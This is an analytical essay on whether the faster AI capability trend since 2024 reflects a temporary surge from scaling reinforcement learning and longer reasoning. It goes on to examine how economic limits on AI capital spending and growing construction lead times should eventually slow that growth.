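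A surge is also easier to recognise once it has ended. In 1999, fibre capacity and chip features were both improving faster than they had a decade earlier. Fibre's faster pace ended within a few years, while chipmakers were still maintaining theirs in 2005.

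## The faster AI trend since 2024 as a possible surge in inputs

AI capabilities have improved roughly twice as fast since 2024 as they did just before, at least in programming and mathematics. One possible reason is that developers began scaling up an input they had barely used, which they could do very quickly for a while. If so, the pace should fall once that input takes up a large part of their budgets.

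### Evidence of a break

In April 2026 Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code. The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a fixed date. They fitted each curve to the early data, used it to predict later models' results, then added one more data point and repeated the process. They ranked the curves mainly by their prediction errors over the following six months, so a close fit to past data wasn't enough for a curve to rank well.

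On every measure except WeirdML, the best predictor was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as steeply. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so it isn't clear whether the pace changed once or has been rising gradually. The label "reasoning model" also covers several changes that developers made within a few months, including more reinforcement learning and more compute for each answer.

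WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that developers haven't focused on in training. The acceleration may therefore be confined to the kinds of work developers train for. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed an acceleration.

On the ECI, Epoch AI's fitted line for reasoning models rises by 14 points a year and the other line by 6, but there was also a jump between the two. In September 2024, the line for reasoning models stood at 137.3 and the other at 132.6. The gap of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the old pace, or one doubling of the time horizon.

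Another Epoch AI analysis puts the break in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. It estimates growth of 8.3 points a year before the break and 15.5 after, a 1.85-fold acceleration (90% interval 1.3 to 3.1). The results differ partly because this analysis required the two trend lines to meet, so it could fit the higher scores only by adjusting the slopes and the date of the break, without a jump between the lines.

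The analysis with joined lines also starts earlier, in December 2021, whereas the one with separate lines starts with GPT-4 in March 2023. In the longer dataset, the best score rose from 109 in December 2021 to 126 for GPT-4, or about 13 points a year, and then by less than one point in almost a year. A dataset that begins with GPT-4 therefore starts at a high point and consists largely of the lull that followed. Some of the apparent acceleration may just be the end of that lull, though the scores from before 2023 are very uncertain.

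### How much input growth the faster trend needs

The 131-day doubling time in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) is a log growth rate of 1.93 a year. With a capability return of 0.454, effective compute would have to grow at a log rate of

$$g_C + g_A = \frac{1.93}{0.454} = 4.25$$

or about 70-fold a year, compared with the 18-fold estimated earlier for compute and algorithms together. The gap depends heavily on the return and on which trend we use:

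| Doubling time of the horizon | Effective compute growth needed, return 0.454 | Return 0.62 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (2019–2025) | 14× a year | 7× a year |
| 165 days (since 2023, older tasks) | 29× | 12× |
| 131 days (since 2023, newer tasks) | 70× | 23× |
| 3.6 months (November 2026) | 160× | 42× |

With a return of 0.62, the 131-day trend requires effective compute to grow 23-fold a year, not far above 18-fold. But this doesn't explain why the pace changed, because with the same return and 18-fold growth before 2024, the horizon would have doubled every 4.7 months then too. A return of 0.62 also implies that algorithms improved less than twofold a year during the older seven-month trend, which again doesn't match the 3.5-fold figure. The trend could have sped up only if inputs grew faster or the return rose.

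Much of the gap comes from a change of tasks. Whitfill and colleagues estimated the return of 0.454 before METR enlarged its suite, so the fairest comparison is with the 165-day trend on the older tasks. Explaining that trend requires 29-fold growth, only about 1.7 times the measured growth. But the newer suite probably measures recent models better. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR reports that the upper bound fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate.

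The ECI presents a similar puzzle. If each doubling of effective compute adds about 2.8 points, fivefold annual growth in training compute would add 6.5 points a year. That would account for all the progress of non-reasoning models and leave nothing for better algorithms, which is hard to believe. Either each doubling adds less than 2.8 points or progress was unusually slow in the period after GPT-4. At 2.8 points per doubling, the newer pace of 14 points a year would need effective compute to grow 32-fold a year.

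Total training compute is unlikely to have caused the break, because its growth since 2020 shows no matching acceleration (though data on the leading labs are thin after early 2025). That leaves a few candidates:

- Reinforcement learning may have grown very quickly from a small base.
- Models may be using more compute each time someone runs them.
- Developers may have found better methods. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, attributes some of the faster progress to reinforcement learning making further gains easier, rather than to greater research effort.
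- The tests may favour the kinds of tasks that developers train for, or parts of the scale that are easy to cross.

The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes of human time could explain some of the early acceleration. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes in 2023, and METR data collected by Epoch AI put OpenAI's o1 at 39 minutes in December 2024. Leading models therefore crossed most of the flat stretch in 2023 and 2024. The flat stretch can't explain rapid growth since then, because those models were already past it.

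### Why reinforcement learning could cause a temporary surge

The argument for a temporary surge depends on five claims:

1. Before 2024, reinforcement learning used a very small share of training compute.
2. Developers could therefore scale it up much faster than their total compute.
3. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning brought a worthwhile gain, even though the amounts involved were small.
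4. Once reinforcement learning takes a large share of compute, it can grow only about as fast as the total.
5. No other neglected input takes its place.

DeepSeek's figure of under 4% for R1-Zero supports the first claim. However, the leading American labs don't publish their shares, so it is hard to predict when a surge would end.

Suppose the share starts at $s_0$, and that compute for reinforcement learning grows at a log rate $g_R$ while total training compute grows at $g_C$. The share reaches a level $s_1$ after

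$$T = \frac{\ln(s_1/s_0)}{g_R - g_C}$$

years. The table shows how long it takes to reach half of training compute if the total grows fivefold a year. The dates assume that the surge began with the first reasoning models in September 2024:

| Starting share | Growth of reinforcement learning | Time to reach half | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.75% | 50-fold a year | 1.1 years | Late 2025 |
| 1% | 50-fold a year | 1.7 years | Mid-2026 |
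| 0.1% | 50-fold a year | 2.7 years | Mid-2027 |
| 1% | 20-fold a year | 2.8 years | Mid-2027 |

All these starting shares and growth rates seem possible, so someone who accepts the whole argument could still be off by more than a year about when the slowdown will come.

The third claim is more open to dispute. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord (2025) argues that reinforcement learning scales surprisingly poorly, and that most of its benefit comes from teaching models to use longer reasoning. He thinks the improvement at a fixed answer length is too small to drive AI progress. If he is right, the surge was mainly in the compute that models use to answer questions.

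The fifth claim can't be tested in advance. Reinforcement learning was a neglected input before 2024, and a forecaster who assumed then that nothing would supplement pre-training would have failed to predict the acceleration.

As in earlier surges, the gains would remain after the pace slowed. If the horizon doubled every 3.5 months instead of every seven months for two years, it would end up about 11 times as long as on the older trend.

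### Longer reasoning as a recurring cost

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, published *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* in October 2025. Inference means running a trained model, and inference scaling means using more compute for each answer. Ord split the improvement from a base model to a reasoning model into the gain from reinforcement learning without a larger compute budget for each answer, and the further gain when the model reasons for longer.

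In his essay, Ord attributes 6 percentage points of the gain on MATH Level 5, a set of difficult mathematics problems, to reinforcement learning alone. Reasoning for up to 30 times as long added another 28 points, or 82% of the total gain. On the two other benchmarks he studied, he attributes 63% and 92% of the gain to longer reasoning.

A 30-fold increase in the cost per answer may be affordable when answers cost very little, but a second such increase would make each answer 900 times as expensive as it was originally. Growth from this source should therefore slow when users are no longer willing to pay or when developers run short of chips to serve them.

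Ryan Greenblatt disputes this conclusion in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. He counts a gain as inference scaling only if it comes from spending more relative to the cost of a person doing the same task. Suppose it costs $5 to run a model on a task that a person would do for $100, and $40 to run its successor on a longer task that a person would do for $800. The successor uses eight times as much compute, but both models cost 5% as much as a person. If the successor cost $400 to run on the longer task, or 50% of the human cost, Greenblatt would call the gain inference scaling.

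Greenblatt's definition seems better suited to the time horizon. A model with a longer horizon takes on longer tasks, so we should expect it to use more compute on each one. This creates an economic limit only if its costs rise faster than human costs. Ord's evidence comes from fixed questions, where longer reasoning clearly raises the cost relative to a person's. It also compares base models with reasoning models, so it bears more directly on the jump in September 2024 than on the steeper slope since then.

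The price of a given level of performance has also been falling by a factor of about 13 a year, so an expensive gain can soon become cheap. Developers can train new models on the results of long reasoning, which may let those models reach the same answers with less reasoning. Longer reasoning may well have produced much of the initial jump, but showing that it also produced the steeper slope would require separate evidence, such as the cost of METR's test runs as a share of the cost of having humans do the same tasks.

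### The slowdown forecast for 2026

The time horizon gives one way to check the forecast, made early in 2026, that seven-month doublings would return in 2026 or 2027. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of about 4.9 hours. A year of growth from there would lead to very different results at each pace:

| Doubling time | Expected horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 16 hours |
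| 131 days | 34 hours |
| 3.6 months | 49 hours |

By November 2026, the best models had reached a time horizon of about 40 hours, or a work week. This was at the upper end of Cotra's January forecast, which was 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. She chose 24 hours because the long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 and she thought progress might have sped up.

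But the starting point is uncertain. If Opus 4.5's true horizon was about 11 hours, the upper bound of METR's interval, reaching 40 hours in a year would require a doubling time of 6.5 months, close to the old pace. METR also changed its tasks during the year, and Kinniment and colleagues warn in the title of their November update that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

The record score on Epoch AI's ECI also rose faster than before, from 155.1 for GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or 15 points a year. At the older pace of 6 points a year, it would have reached about 158.

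No model had beaten Fable 5 by mid-August, when the trend line had risen to 164.5. The shortfall was too small to indicate a slowdown, because Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for the next record ran from 161.2 to 169.9. More than three months had also passed between the records set by o1 in December 2024 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025.

These results are strong evidence against a return to the seven-month pace in 2026. They don't rule out a later return, but they make it harder to argue that the faster trend is a surge in inputs if reinforcement learning started with a large share of training compute. If reinforcement learning had grown 50-fold a year since September 2024 while total compute grew fivefold, it would have passed half of training compute by November 2026 unless its starting share was below about 0.3%. If the fast pace lasts until the end of 2027, the starting share would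 have to be below 0.03%. Slower growth in reinforcement learning would allow a larger starting share, but would also make it a less likely cause of such a large acceleration.

The areas where models have improved most are still consistent with reinforcement learning playing an important role. Newsroom America describes continued exponential gains on tasks whose answers a program can check, which is where reinforcement learning works best. But these tasks are also easier to include in benchmarks, so some of this pattern would appear even if developers had improved models in another way.

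### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd counts about six months of progress over that period on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which includes internal benchmarks. He reports that outside estimates put the model at about 161 on Epoch AI's version, and that even that may be slightly too high.

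The table compares several models with the Epoch AI trend on their release dates. The score for Mythos Preview is the outside estimate:

| Model | Date | ECI | Trend | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150.0 | 154.3 | −4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | 157.1 | −2.2 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | about 161 | 159.5 | about +1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 155.9 | 159.9 | −3.9 |
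| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 | +1.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 | +0.5 |

Mythos Preview was at most five or six weeks ahead of the field's trend, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was just as far ahead two weeks later. Anthropic's earlier models had been behind the trend, so a large jump for Anthropic could be mostly catching up. Todd thinks the two indices also differ because Anthropic's version probably gives more weight to coding and multi-step tasks, while mathematics has more influence at the top of Epoch AI's index.

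He considers four explanations for the apparent jump: chance, an unusually large increase in training compute, general skills that help with long tasks of every kind, and more productive researchers. He finds chance and compute the most plausible. Mythos Preview costs about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests the model is about five times as large. A company can't repeat such an increase every two months.

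The increase in compute wouldn't have to be huge. Making six months of progress in two months means getting four months ahead, which is 4.7 points at 14 points a year. If each doubling of effective compute adds 2.8 points, that lead requires 1.7 doublings, so about 3.2 times as much training compute as expected would be enough.

However, nobody outside Anthropic knows how much compute the model used. Greenblatt has guessed about 10²⁷ operations. A run of that size would be large for Anthropic but not for the field, since fivefold annual growth from GPT-4's training compute would give almost three times as much by April 2026. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research but withheld the details.

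METR's tests couldn't answer the question either. Todd expected the model's 50% horizon to be about 40 hours, longer than any task in the suite, so he recommended watching the 80% horizon, which he expected to be about 6 hours. When METR added an early version of the model in May, it included its warning about measurements above 16 hours.

A one-time increase in compute should produce a jump followed by growth at the old rate. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models could fit this pattern, but that the unreleased models METR added in November make this interpretation hard to defend. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted the data and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits well. A one-time increase in compute could explain the jump, but the steeper slope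 needs a continuing cause, and there are still few models to estimate it from.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says AI-assisted research is probably the main cause of the recent acceleration, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR measured that acceleration against the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, so its finding doesn't explain the break in 2024.

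## Why AI spending cannot keep outgrowing the economy

Most of the growth in training compute has come from larger budgets, which the rest of the economy ultimately has to pay for. Nine large cloud companies are on course to spend $957 billion on capital projects in 2026, or about 0.75% of world output. If that spending rose 60% every year, it would reach 3% of world output in a little over three years and 10% in a little over six.

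### The argument and its formula

The case for an eventual slowdown has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI spending is growing faster than economic output.
2. AI spending can take only a limited share of output.
3. Output growth will not speed up enough to match the growth in spending.
4. Growth in AI spending must therefore fall, in the end, to the growth rate of output.

The formula for how long the current pace can last is short. If spending has a log growth rate of $g_I$ and output has one of $g_Y$, the spending share grows at $g_I - g_Y$. Starting from a share $s$, it reaches a ceiling $s_{\max}$ after

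$$T = \frac{\ln(s_{\max}/s)}{g_I - g_Y}$$

years.

The research firm TrendForce forecasts that capital expenditure (capex) by the nine companies will rise 106% in 2026 and another 60% in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026) uses the October forecasts of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which put world output at just over $128 trillion in 2026, about $20 trillion more than in 2023. That is growth of 5.8% a year in current dollars, or a log rate of 0.057.

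The IMF's headline growth forecasts are lower, at 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027 (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*), but they exclude inflation. Companies report capex in current dollars, so the formula should use output growth in current dollars too.

The table starts from the 2026 share of 0.75% and shows how many years the share would take to reach various ceilings:

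| Ceiling, share of world output | Spending grows 106% a year | 60% a year | 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.5 | 2.4 | 7.8 |
| 3% | 2.1 | 3.4 | 11 |
| 5% | 2.9 | 4.6 | 15 |
| 10% | 3.9 | 6.3 | 21 |
| 20% | 4.9 | 8.0 | 26 |

Raising the ceiling on AI spending adds surprisingly little time. If spending grows 60% a year, doubling the ceiling adds only 1.7 years, and raising it tenfold, from 2% to 20% of the economy, adds less than six. The growth rate matters much more, so forecasters who disagree widely about how much the world could spend on AI should still roughly agree about when the current pace must end.

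The formula assumes that spending keeps growing at the same rate until it reaches the ceiling. Boards and lenders would probably become cautious before then, so growth could start to fall sooner and the share could take longer to level off. The years in the table are best read as the longest that each growth rate could last.

### One training run, one lab and the whole industry

People often apply the share-of-output argument to the cost of one training run, one lab's compute budget, and the industry's capital spending. These quantities differ in size by a factor of several hundred and grow at different rates.

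The example training run uses 10²⁷ operations, which would cost $2.2 billion at the price used earlier for GPT-4. The example lab is Anthropic, whose compute and infrastructure bill for the third quarter of 2026 is about $39 billion at a yearly rate. The ceilings below are illustrative: 3% of world output for the industry, a third of that for one lab, and a tenth of the lab's budget for one run.

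| Quantity | Share of world output now | Growth per year | Ceiling | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One training run, $2.2 billion | 0.0017% | 3.5× | 0.1% | 3.4 |
| One lab's compute, $39 billion | 0.031% | 4× | 1% | 2.6 |
| Nine cloud companies' capex, $957 billion | 0.75% | 1.6× | 3% | 3.4 |

The smaller quantities start much further below their ceilings but grow much faster, so all three reach their ceilings at about the same time. Pairing the current level of one quantity with the growth rate of another gives badly wrong answers. The industry's present share combined with the growth rate of training runs would put spending at 3% of world output in 14 months. The cost of one run combined with the industry's growth rate would give 18 years.

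The three amounts also can't be added together. Cloud companies buy chips and rent them to labs, so what labs pay for compute helps cover the cloud companies' capital spending from earlier years.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of transformative AI capped spending on a single training run at 1% of the largest economy's output. She assumed that spending on the largest run would double every two years in the long term. At that pace, the cost of a run would take about 17 years to grow from $2.2 billion to 1% of US output, but it would take only about four years if it grew 3.5-fold a year. Spending has approached her cap, which was not especially low, much faster than she expected.

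### How much of the economy AI takes now

The nine companies' $957 billion equals 2.9% of US output, which is $32.64 trillion. This percentage means little because four of the companies (ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu) are Chinese, and the American ones also build data centres abroad.

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, count only spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. The five companies spent $381 billion in 2025, forecast $755 billion for 2026, and may spend $1,090 billion in 2027, although none has issued formal guidance for that year. These sums equal 1.2%, 2.4% and 3.4% of US output. Wachter and Wachter warn that the ratios are approximate because they divide worldwide spending by US output alone.

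Some of the money pays for warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud computing. The same five companies spent $155 billion in 2022, before the AI boom. Subtracting that from the 2026 forecast leaves $600 billion for AI. If 70% of it goes to sites in the United States, AI investment there is about $420 billion, or 1.3% of US output.

Epoch AI measures this spending more directly by adding up data-centre construction, networking equipment, and spending on computers above the 2015–2022 trend. The total was about 0.8% of US output in early 2026. It should be lower than the 1.3% figure, which covers the whole year, because spending was still rising steeply. Epoch AI's estimate could be too high, because some of the above-trend computers may be in ordinary offices, or too low, because companies may have cut other computer purchases to pay for AI.

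AI spending alone would reach 3% of world output slightly sooner than total capex would, because it is growing faster. The five companies' total capex would rise 44% in 2027, while the part above the 2022 level, counted here as AI spending, would rise 56%. At those rates, total capex would reach 3% of world output in 5.2 years and the AI part in 4.8.

Whether to compare AI spending with US or world output depends on what limits the spending. Customers all over the world can pay for AI, so world output is the better guide to revenue. Builders, electricians and power stations have to be near the data centres, so if a shortage of them limits spending, that limit would depend on the size of the local economy.

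### Growth forecasts and rising prices

The fall in growth from 106% in 2026 to 60% in 2027 is still only a forecast, and forecasts have repeatedly been too low. In October 2025, TrendForce's *CSP CapEx to Soar Past US$520 Billion in 2026* (2025) implied growth of about 24% for 2026, from $420 billion to $520 billion across eight companies. In May 2026, TrendForce's *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx* (2026) forecast that nine companies would spend $830 billion, a rise of 79%. Five months later the forecast was $957 billion. TrendForce has already raised its growth forecast for 2027 from 50% to 60%.

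In Wachter and Wachter's figures from company filings, the five companies' capex rose 51% in 2024 and 69% in 2025, and the companies' plans imply a 98% rise in 2026. By contrast, a commentary by the asset manager AllianceBernstein, published by Advisor Perspectives, argues that growth in AI capex may have peaked at 85% in 2024, compared with an estimated 76% in 2026. AllianceBernstein also expects the five companies to spend nearly $1.6 trillion in 2030, which would mean average growth of only about 20% a year from 2026.

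Part of the rise in spending comes from higher equipment prices. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers' 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) notes that higher component costs are adding to budgets. The effect looks largest for memory chips. According to Evertiq's *Memory to account for 68% of cloud giant CapEx by 2027* (2026), TrendForce expects memory to take 47% of major cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, because of soaring prices and larger orders.

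If those shares are applied to the October totals, memory spending would rise from $450 billion to about $1,040 billion, while spending on everything else would fall from $507 billion to $490 billion. TrendForce made the two forecasts at different times, so the exact numbers are not very reliable. But if they are roughly right, spending could grow by the full 60% a year, using up its room to grow as a share of output, while computing power grew much more slowly.

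### What past investment booms suggest about the ceiling

Nobody knows the highest share of output that an economy would spend on AI. One way to guess is to look at earlier investment booms. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), a paper for the Brookings Institution, estimates that US investment in AI infrastructure will total $10.3 trillion over 2025–2032, an average of 3.63% of output. That would be a larger share than in any of the American canal, railway, electrification, highway or telecommunications booms.

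His figures changed between the March and September drafts, so the table gives ranges where both are known:

| US investment boom | Period | Average share of US output |
|---|---|---|
| Railways | 1865 or 1870 to 1890 | 2.2–2.4% |
| Electrification | 1905–1925 | 1.1% |
| Interstate highways | 1956–1973 | 1.6% |
| Telecommunications and fibre | 1996–2003 | 0.8–1.1% |
| AI infrastructure, projected | 2025–2032 | 2.8–3.6% |

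Other published shares look inconsistent with these mainly because they describe a single year. The investor Tunguz gives a peak of 6% for railways, and Wachter and Wachter cite a peak of about 1.5% for telecommunications. Comparing averages is fairer, and on that basis AI's share in 2025 was already close to that of the telecommunications boom, while its forecast share for 2026 is close to that of the railways.

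Both drafts cover 1996–2003 for telecommunications but give 0.8% and 1.10%, so the dates can't explain that difference and Van Nieuwerburgh must have changed what he counts. EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026) reports his warning that the historical figures have different bases. He also thinks the railway share may be too low because it leaves out locomotives and rolling stock. A claim that AI will exceed the railways by half is therefore less certain than a claim that it will far exceed telecommunications.

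The AI projection rose for a clearer reason. Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft assumed 200 gigawatts of new data centres at a total cost of $8.2 trillion. The September draft assumes 183 gigawatts will be finished by 2032, but also counts money spent by then on another 118 gigawatts due later. At $41 billion per gigawatt, the finished sites account for about $7.5 trillion, and the later ones for the remaining $2.8 trillion.

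Even if the whole $10.3 trillion in this record-breaking scenario is spent, annual spending growth should fall to half the 60% forecast for 2027, or less. If we use the five companies' worldwide capex as a stand-in for US investment in 2025–2027, about $8.1 trillion remains for the following five years. Spending would need to grow only 13% a year after 2027 to use that up. If just 70% of the early capex was in the United States, spending would need to grow 29% a year.

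In wartime, an economy can devote a much larger share of its output to one purpose. Tunguz puts peak US spending on the Second World War at 37.8% of output. If AI capex grew 60% a year, it would take 9.5 years to reach that share of world output. But the wartime government could ration goods, direct factories and borrow from a public that believed the alternative was defeat. Private investors who expect a return are unlikely to spend nearly as large a share, although a race between governments might raise the limit.

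Past booms show what investors were willing to pay for railways or fibre, but AI could be worth more, so these booms are more useful as a warning that the current path is unusual than as a limit on spending. The revenue AI would have to generate is a better argument for a ceiling.

### What AI has to earn

Wachter and Wachter assume that AI equipment loses a quarter of its value each year and that investors require a 15% return. Each dollar of AI capital therefore has to earn 40 cents a year, of which 25 cents replaces worn-out or obsolete equipment and 15 cents goes to investors. In their model, a third of the AI sector's output goes to capital, and the rest goes to labour and other inputs.

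These assumptions link investment to revenue. Once the stock of AI capital stops growing, yearly investment only has to cover replacement, so its share of AI output is

$$\frac{1}{3} \times \frac{0.25}{0.40} \approx 0.21$$

The industry can then keep investing 3% of world output only if AI produces about 14% of world output, or $18 trillion a year at today's prices. Investing 5% would require AI to produce 24%. While the stock is still growing, companies can invest more than a fifth of what AI produces, but only by betting on future revenue.

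Wachter and Wachter estimate that the capex planned up to 2027 already requires an AI sector producing about $2.3 trillion a year, though their stated assumptions give closer to $2.0 trillion. The result depends on how long chips remain useful. If equipment lost only 15% of its value each year, a dollar of capital would have to earn 30 cents instead of 40, and the same investment would support a larger stock of equipment.

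Until recently, the companies funded most of their AI spending from their own profits, so they could ignore lenders' doubts. Liberty Street Economics' *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026), from the New York Fed, reports that the largest American technology companies first spent more on capital investment than they earned from operations in the third quarter of 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh dates a similar shift to 2026. The two dates are consistent if the first refers to a single quarter and the second to a full year.

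Outside money can prolong the growth in spending, but it makes that growth depend on investors' confidence. *Financing the AI boom* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, judges the risks to financial stability moderate but says the boom can last only if AI companies meet high earnings expectations. Van Nieuwerburgh adds that leases, joint ventures and specially created companies can hide how much debt is tied to each data centre. If investors lost confidence, spending could fall well before it reached any limit set by the size of the economy.

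### What if AI makes the economy grow faster?

The most serious objection is to the third premise. If AI raises output, a fixed share of output is worth more money, so the limit on AI spending rises as spending approaches it. Epoch AI's GATE model, published in 2025, includes this feedback. Investment buys compute, compute automates more tasks, automation raises output, and the extra output can pay for more investment.

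The feedback is real, but to sustain capex's current growth of 60% a year at a constant share of output, it would have to make output grow 60% a year too, doubling every 18 months. Wachter and Wachter quote Elon Musk's forecast that the economy will double in five or six years, far faster than most economists expect. If the whole world economy grew at the rate Musk forecasts, capex growing at 60% a year would reach 3% of output in 4.0 years instead of 3.4.

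Wachter and Wachter try to infer AI's effect on growth from how much companies invest in it. They reason that companies wouldn't risk so much money unless they expected AI to become far more productive. In their model, the capital a company wants is proportional to its productivity, so a jump in desired capital implies a jump in expected productivity.

They start with the $155 billion that the five companies spent in 2022. If this only replaced the quarter of their capital that wore out each year, the capital stock was $620 billion. The companies are then set to invest $2,452 billion over 2024–2027. Suppose they enlarge the stock by a factor $m$ in the first year and spend the next three replacing what wears out. Then

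$$m = \frac{2452/620 + 1 - 0.25}{1 + 3 \times 0.25} \approx 2.7$$

Productivity in the AI sector must therefore have risen about 2.7-fold to justify the spending. Wachter and Wachter then allow for two further jumps of the same size, in 2029 and 2030, each with a 50% chance. This gives three scenarios:

| Scenario | Chance | Extra US output | AI share of output | Yearly AI investment after 2030 |
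|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate, no further jump | 25% | 5% | 8% | $441 billion |
| Transformative, one jump | 50% | 20% | 19% | $1,186 billion |
| Singularity, two jumps | 25% | 58% | 39% | $3,192 billion |

A larger economy on its own does little to postpone the slowdown. If world output rose by the same percentages, capex growing at 60% a year would reach any given share of output about six weeks later in the moderate scenario, five months later in the transformative one and 13 months later in the singularity one.

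AI's share of output matters more than the extra growth. An AI sector that produces 39% of output can support about five times the investment share of one that produces 8%. Success in AI would therefore raise the share that investors are willing to commit, so the objection to the third premise is actually an objection to the second.

Yet growth in spending slows in all three scenarios. In the moderate scenario, yearly investment after 2030 is 60% below the 2027 estimate, because companies have finished building up their capital and only need to replace it. In the transformative scenario, it is 9% above that estimate. Investment is well above the 2027 level only in the singularity scenario, where reaching $3,192 billion by 2031 would take growth of about 31% a year, half the rate forecast for 2027.

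There are good reasons to doubt that output will rise this much. The method measures what managers believe, and managers can be wrong, as they were about fibre in the late 1990s. Companies in a race may also each invest as if they will win most of the market, so that together they build more than any consistent forecast would justify. Wachter and Wachter raise both problems. They repeated the calculation for each company as if it expected to be the sole survivor, and still found productivity jumps ranging from 2.0-fold for Amazon to 6.1-fold for Oracle. This weakens the objection about racing, but doesn't rule out that all the companies are too optimistic.

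The method uses high investment as evidence of future growth, so that growth can't be independent evidence that the investment is affordable.

Estimates that don't start from investment are much lower. Wachter and Wachter cite Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate, based on the tasks AI can do, that AI will raise productivity by about 0.7 percentage points over ten years. AllianceBernstein finds that researchers' estimates of AI's effect on growth average about 1% and range from 0% to 3.5%. Even if growth were 3.5 percentage points higher every year, capex would reach 3% of world output less than four months later than it otherwise would.

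中国证券报's *IMF小幅上调全球增长预期 AI投资支撑经济韧性* (2026) reports that the IMF also tested an optimistic scenario, in which AI investment is larger and more productive than in its main forecast and the gains come sooner. World output in 2029 is still only 0.6% higher, which would postpone the ceiling by about five days if AI spending grows 60% a year. However, Kurtenbach notes that the main forecast assumes the boom in AI demand will moderate, so it is not independent evidence that AI spending growth must slow.

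The gains may also arrive too late to pay for the current boom. Liberty Street Economics describes a "productivity J-curve", in which companies first divert staff and money to reorganising their work and preparing their data. Measured productivity can fall during this phase even if the technology is improving. If capex grew 60% a year, it would more than quadruple during a three-year delay, and investors would have to finance that increase before the extra output existed.

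Managers may instead invest too little, out of risk aversion or a wish to protect monopoly profits. Wachter and Wachter point out that AI's true effect on output would then be larger than they infer. They also consider the prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". If that means 300 million extra workers, each producing as much as an average cognitive worker, it would add $52 trillion a year to output and make the world economy 41% larger than it is today. But at 60% growth, capex would use up the extra room for spending in about ten months.

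## Construction times and other limits that bind first

AI spending could slow years before it nears 3% or 10% of world output, because companies can't buy chips that haven't been made or run them at sites without power. Larger orders also take longer to fill, so investors wait longer to find out whether the previous order paid off.

### Why investors scale in steps

In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho argue that these delays will soon slow the growth of labs' compute. They doubt the implication of economic models such as GATE that investing $25 trillion in AI immediately would be optimal, because the returns are very uncertain and a mistake on that scale would be extremely costly. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. Edelman and Ho expect investors to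 increase their spending in steps of about tenfold, and to see what each step earns before they pay for the next.

How long they wait depends on the lead time, which runs from planning a project to deploying the resulting model. Lead times grow because larger projects need things that take longer to build:

| What the lab needs | Compute investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
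| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 0.5 years |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

From the top row to the bottom, investment rises about 10,000-fold and the lead time grows by four to five years, so each tenfold increase adds roughly a year on average. The last increase, from $30 billion to $300 billion, adds about two years because existing factories could no longer make enough chips.

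Longer lead times also make each investment riskier. If a lab expects demand to grow between 3-fold and 10-fold a year, its high estimate is 3.3 times its low one after one year, 11 times after two and 123 times after four. Anthropic's chief financial officer, Rao, similarly warned that small changes in weekly or monthly growth can lead to very different outcomes within a year or two (24/7 Wall St., 2026).

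### How a growing delay lowers the growth rate

A fixed delay wouldn't change the growth rate. If every project took a year longer, every level of compute would arrive a year late, and the line on a logarithmic chart would move to the right with the same slope. If the delay grows with scale, the levels arrive further apart in time, so the line gets flatter.

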